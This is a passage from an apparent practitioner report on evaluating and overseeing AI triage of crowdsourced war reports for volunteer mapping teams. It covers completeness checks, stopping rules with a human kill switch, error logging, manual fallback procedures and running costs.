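The LLMs mostly repeated what people had posted, and the posts lacked most of the official figures. Kumar checked 50 official figures that software had not found in the tweets, and 45 were missing, so a better model could not have recovered those 45 from the same posts. In every comparison, the LLM reports gave their date and issuing organisation less often than professional reports did.

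The study is limited because all the LLM reports came from one family of models and only Kumar checked the judging, agreeing with the main judge on 91 of 100 items. The comparison of figures does not depend on those judges, but it uses software to match numbers, which can produce coincidental matches.

A mapping team can test its own summaries in two steps. First, a volunteer opens the source of every number, place and time in 30 summaries and marks whether the source supports it. Then the volunteer lists the events the team confirmed that day and counts how many each summary left out. Asking another LLM for a general quality rating is a poor substitute, because Kumar found no reliable link between such ratings and completeness. The volunteer should also look for personal details, since the LLMs could copy phone numbers and email addresses from posts.

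### Evidence from live wars

Nobody appears to have published a field evaluation of AI triage in a live war that uses contributors' reports, gives error rates and compares the system with unaided volunteers. The closest evidence comes from Insecurity Insight's classifier, which sorts news articles rather than contributors' reports. After its launch, staff confirmed 154 relevant articles a week, up from 43, and reviewed about three times as many articles as before. Some of the gain came from new sources, because the system now collected 23 times as many articles. The results do not show how many relevant articles the classifier missed after launch.

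Other accounts include fewer measurements. Mahanta and Johnson describe errors in Myanmar and the Palestinian territories but give no error rates. Ali and colleagues relied mainly on volunteers' own accounts. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) reports, without giving figures, that an "AI Situation Room" piloted in crises reduced mental overload. According to the innovation foundation Nesta, Sentry in Syria used machine learning to gather social media posts about aircraft. The estimates of lives saved, however, cover the whole warning system.

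A small team could add useful evidence by publishing the results of even a modest trial. The team should fix any weakness an attacker could exploit before describing it.

### Rules for stopping

The team should write its stopping rules before the trial, when nobody has yet spent months making the system work. These numbers are starting points:

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The AI exposes a contributor's identity | Switches off the whole system at once |
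| An AI error contributes to a false urgent alert | Switches off that function and reviews the case |
| A week's 70 random checks find five or more avoidable dangers ranked too low | Returns to a silent trial |
| Urgent reports wait longer than in the baseline for two weeks | Goes back to the old order |
| Recall in one language is 15 points below the average | Has people read every report in that language |
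| The provider changes the model | Repeats the test on old reports before using it again |

A threshold of five allows for chance variation. If 2 percent of low-ranked reports describe an avoidable danger, the team will find five or more in only about one week in 75. If the rate rises to 6 percent, the rule has a nearly 90 percent chance of stopping the system within four weeks. Because that is slow, the team should also act on any single error that could have killed someone.

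One named person on each shift needs the power to switch the AI off without asking anyone. This should not be the person who built it, because they may be reluctant to switch it off. Restarting it should take two people and a written reason.

The error log records the date, the kind of error, the language and region, who noticed it and what resulted. It leaves out anything that could identify a contributor. Volunteers should log human mistakes and near misses too, or the AI will look worse than the people using it. Even minor entries are useful because together they show which errors recur. At Data Friendly Space, analysts corrected isolated errors themselves and passed repeated ones to the technical team.

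### Working without the AI

If the AI fails while reports keep arriving, volunteers can spend 30 seconds on each report, checking only whether people can still avoid a danger. This takes 70 minutes for 140 reports. Sorting them by hand at three minutes each would take 420 minutes, almost a quarter of the team's 1,800 minutes. Volunteers need instructions for the quick check on paper or stored offline, along with the list of categories and each other's contact details.

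The team also needs practice triaging reports without the AI. A volunteer in Sudan told Ali and colleagues that people should learn a task before handing it to AI, or "instead of it being your assistant, you become its assistant." The team could switch the AI off for one shift a month and measure how long urgent reports wait.

A shutdown in the contributors' country causes the opposite problem: the AI works, but few reports arrive. When the connection returns, weeks of old messages may come at once. The ranking rule uses the age of the information, so the team should put messages with no stated time in a separate group. Power cuts can also delay volunteers' work and create backlogs, as one volunteer in Sudan described.

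### What it costs an unpaid team

The software itself can be cheap. Insecurity Insight's classifier runs on a rented server with four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, less than many laptops have. An LLM billed per report costs more when the team needs it most, since a night with 300 extra reports would triple the usual daily bill. A spending limit prevents an unexpectedly large bill but could cut off the service during an attack, so the team should set a warning well below the limit and keep a few months' fees in reserve.

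Volunteers' time may matter more than the money. Suppose the AI saves all 420 minutes the team spends sorting each day. Removing identifying details takes 140 minutes, ten random checks take 180, and the log and weekly tests take 30. That leaves 70 minutes a day, enough for about four more checks. With so little time saved, the main reason to keep the system would be that urgent reports get a first look sooner.

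Someone also has to maintain the system after the initial enthusiasm fades. ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information* describes how the UN's humanitarian information service built prototypes for translating reports and extracting key figures, but staffing changes ended the work before testing was complete. In *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, Utkar (2026) advises organisations to decide, before expanding a system, who will update the data and retrain the models. An unpaid team should name two people to do this, so that the work continues if one leaves. If it cannot find two, it may only be able to safely maintain a simpler tool that groups duplicate reports.
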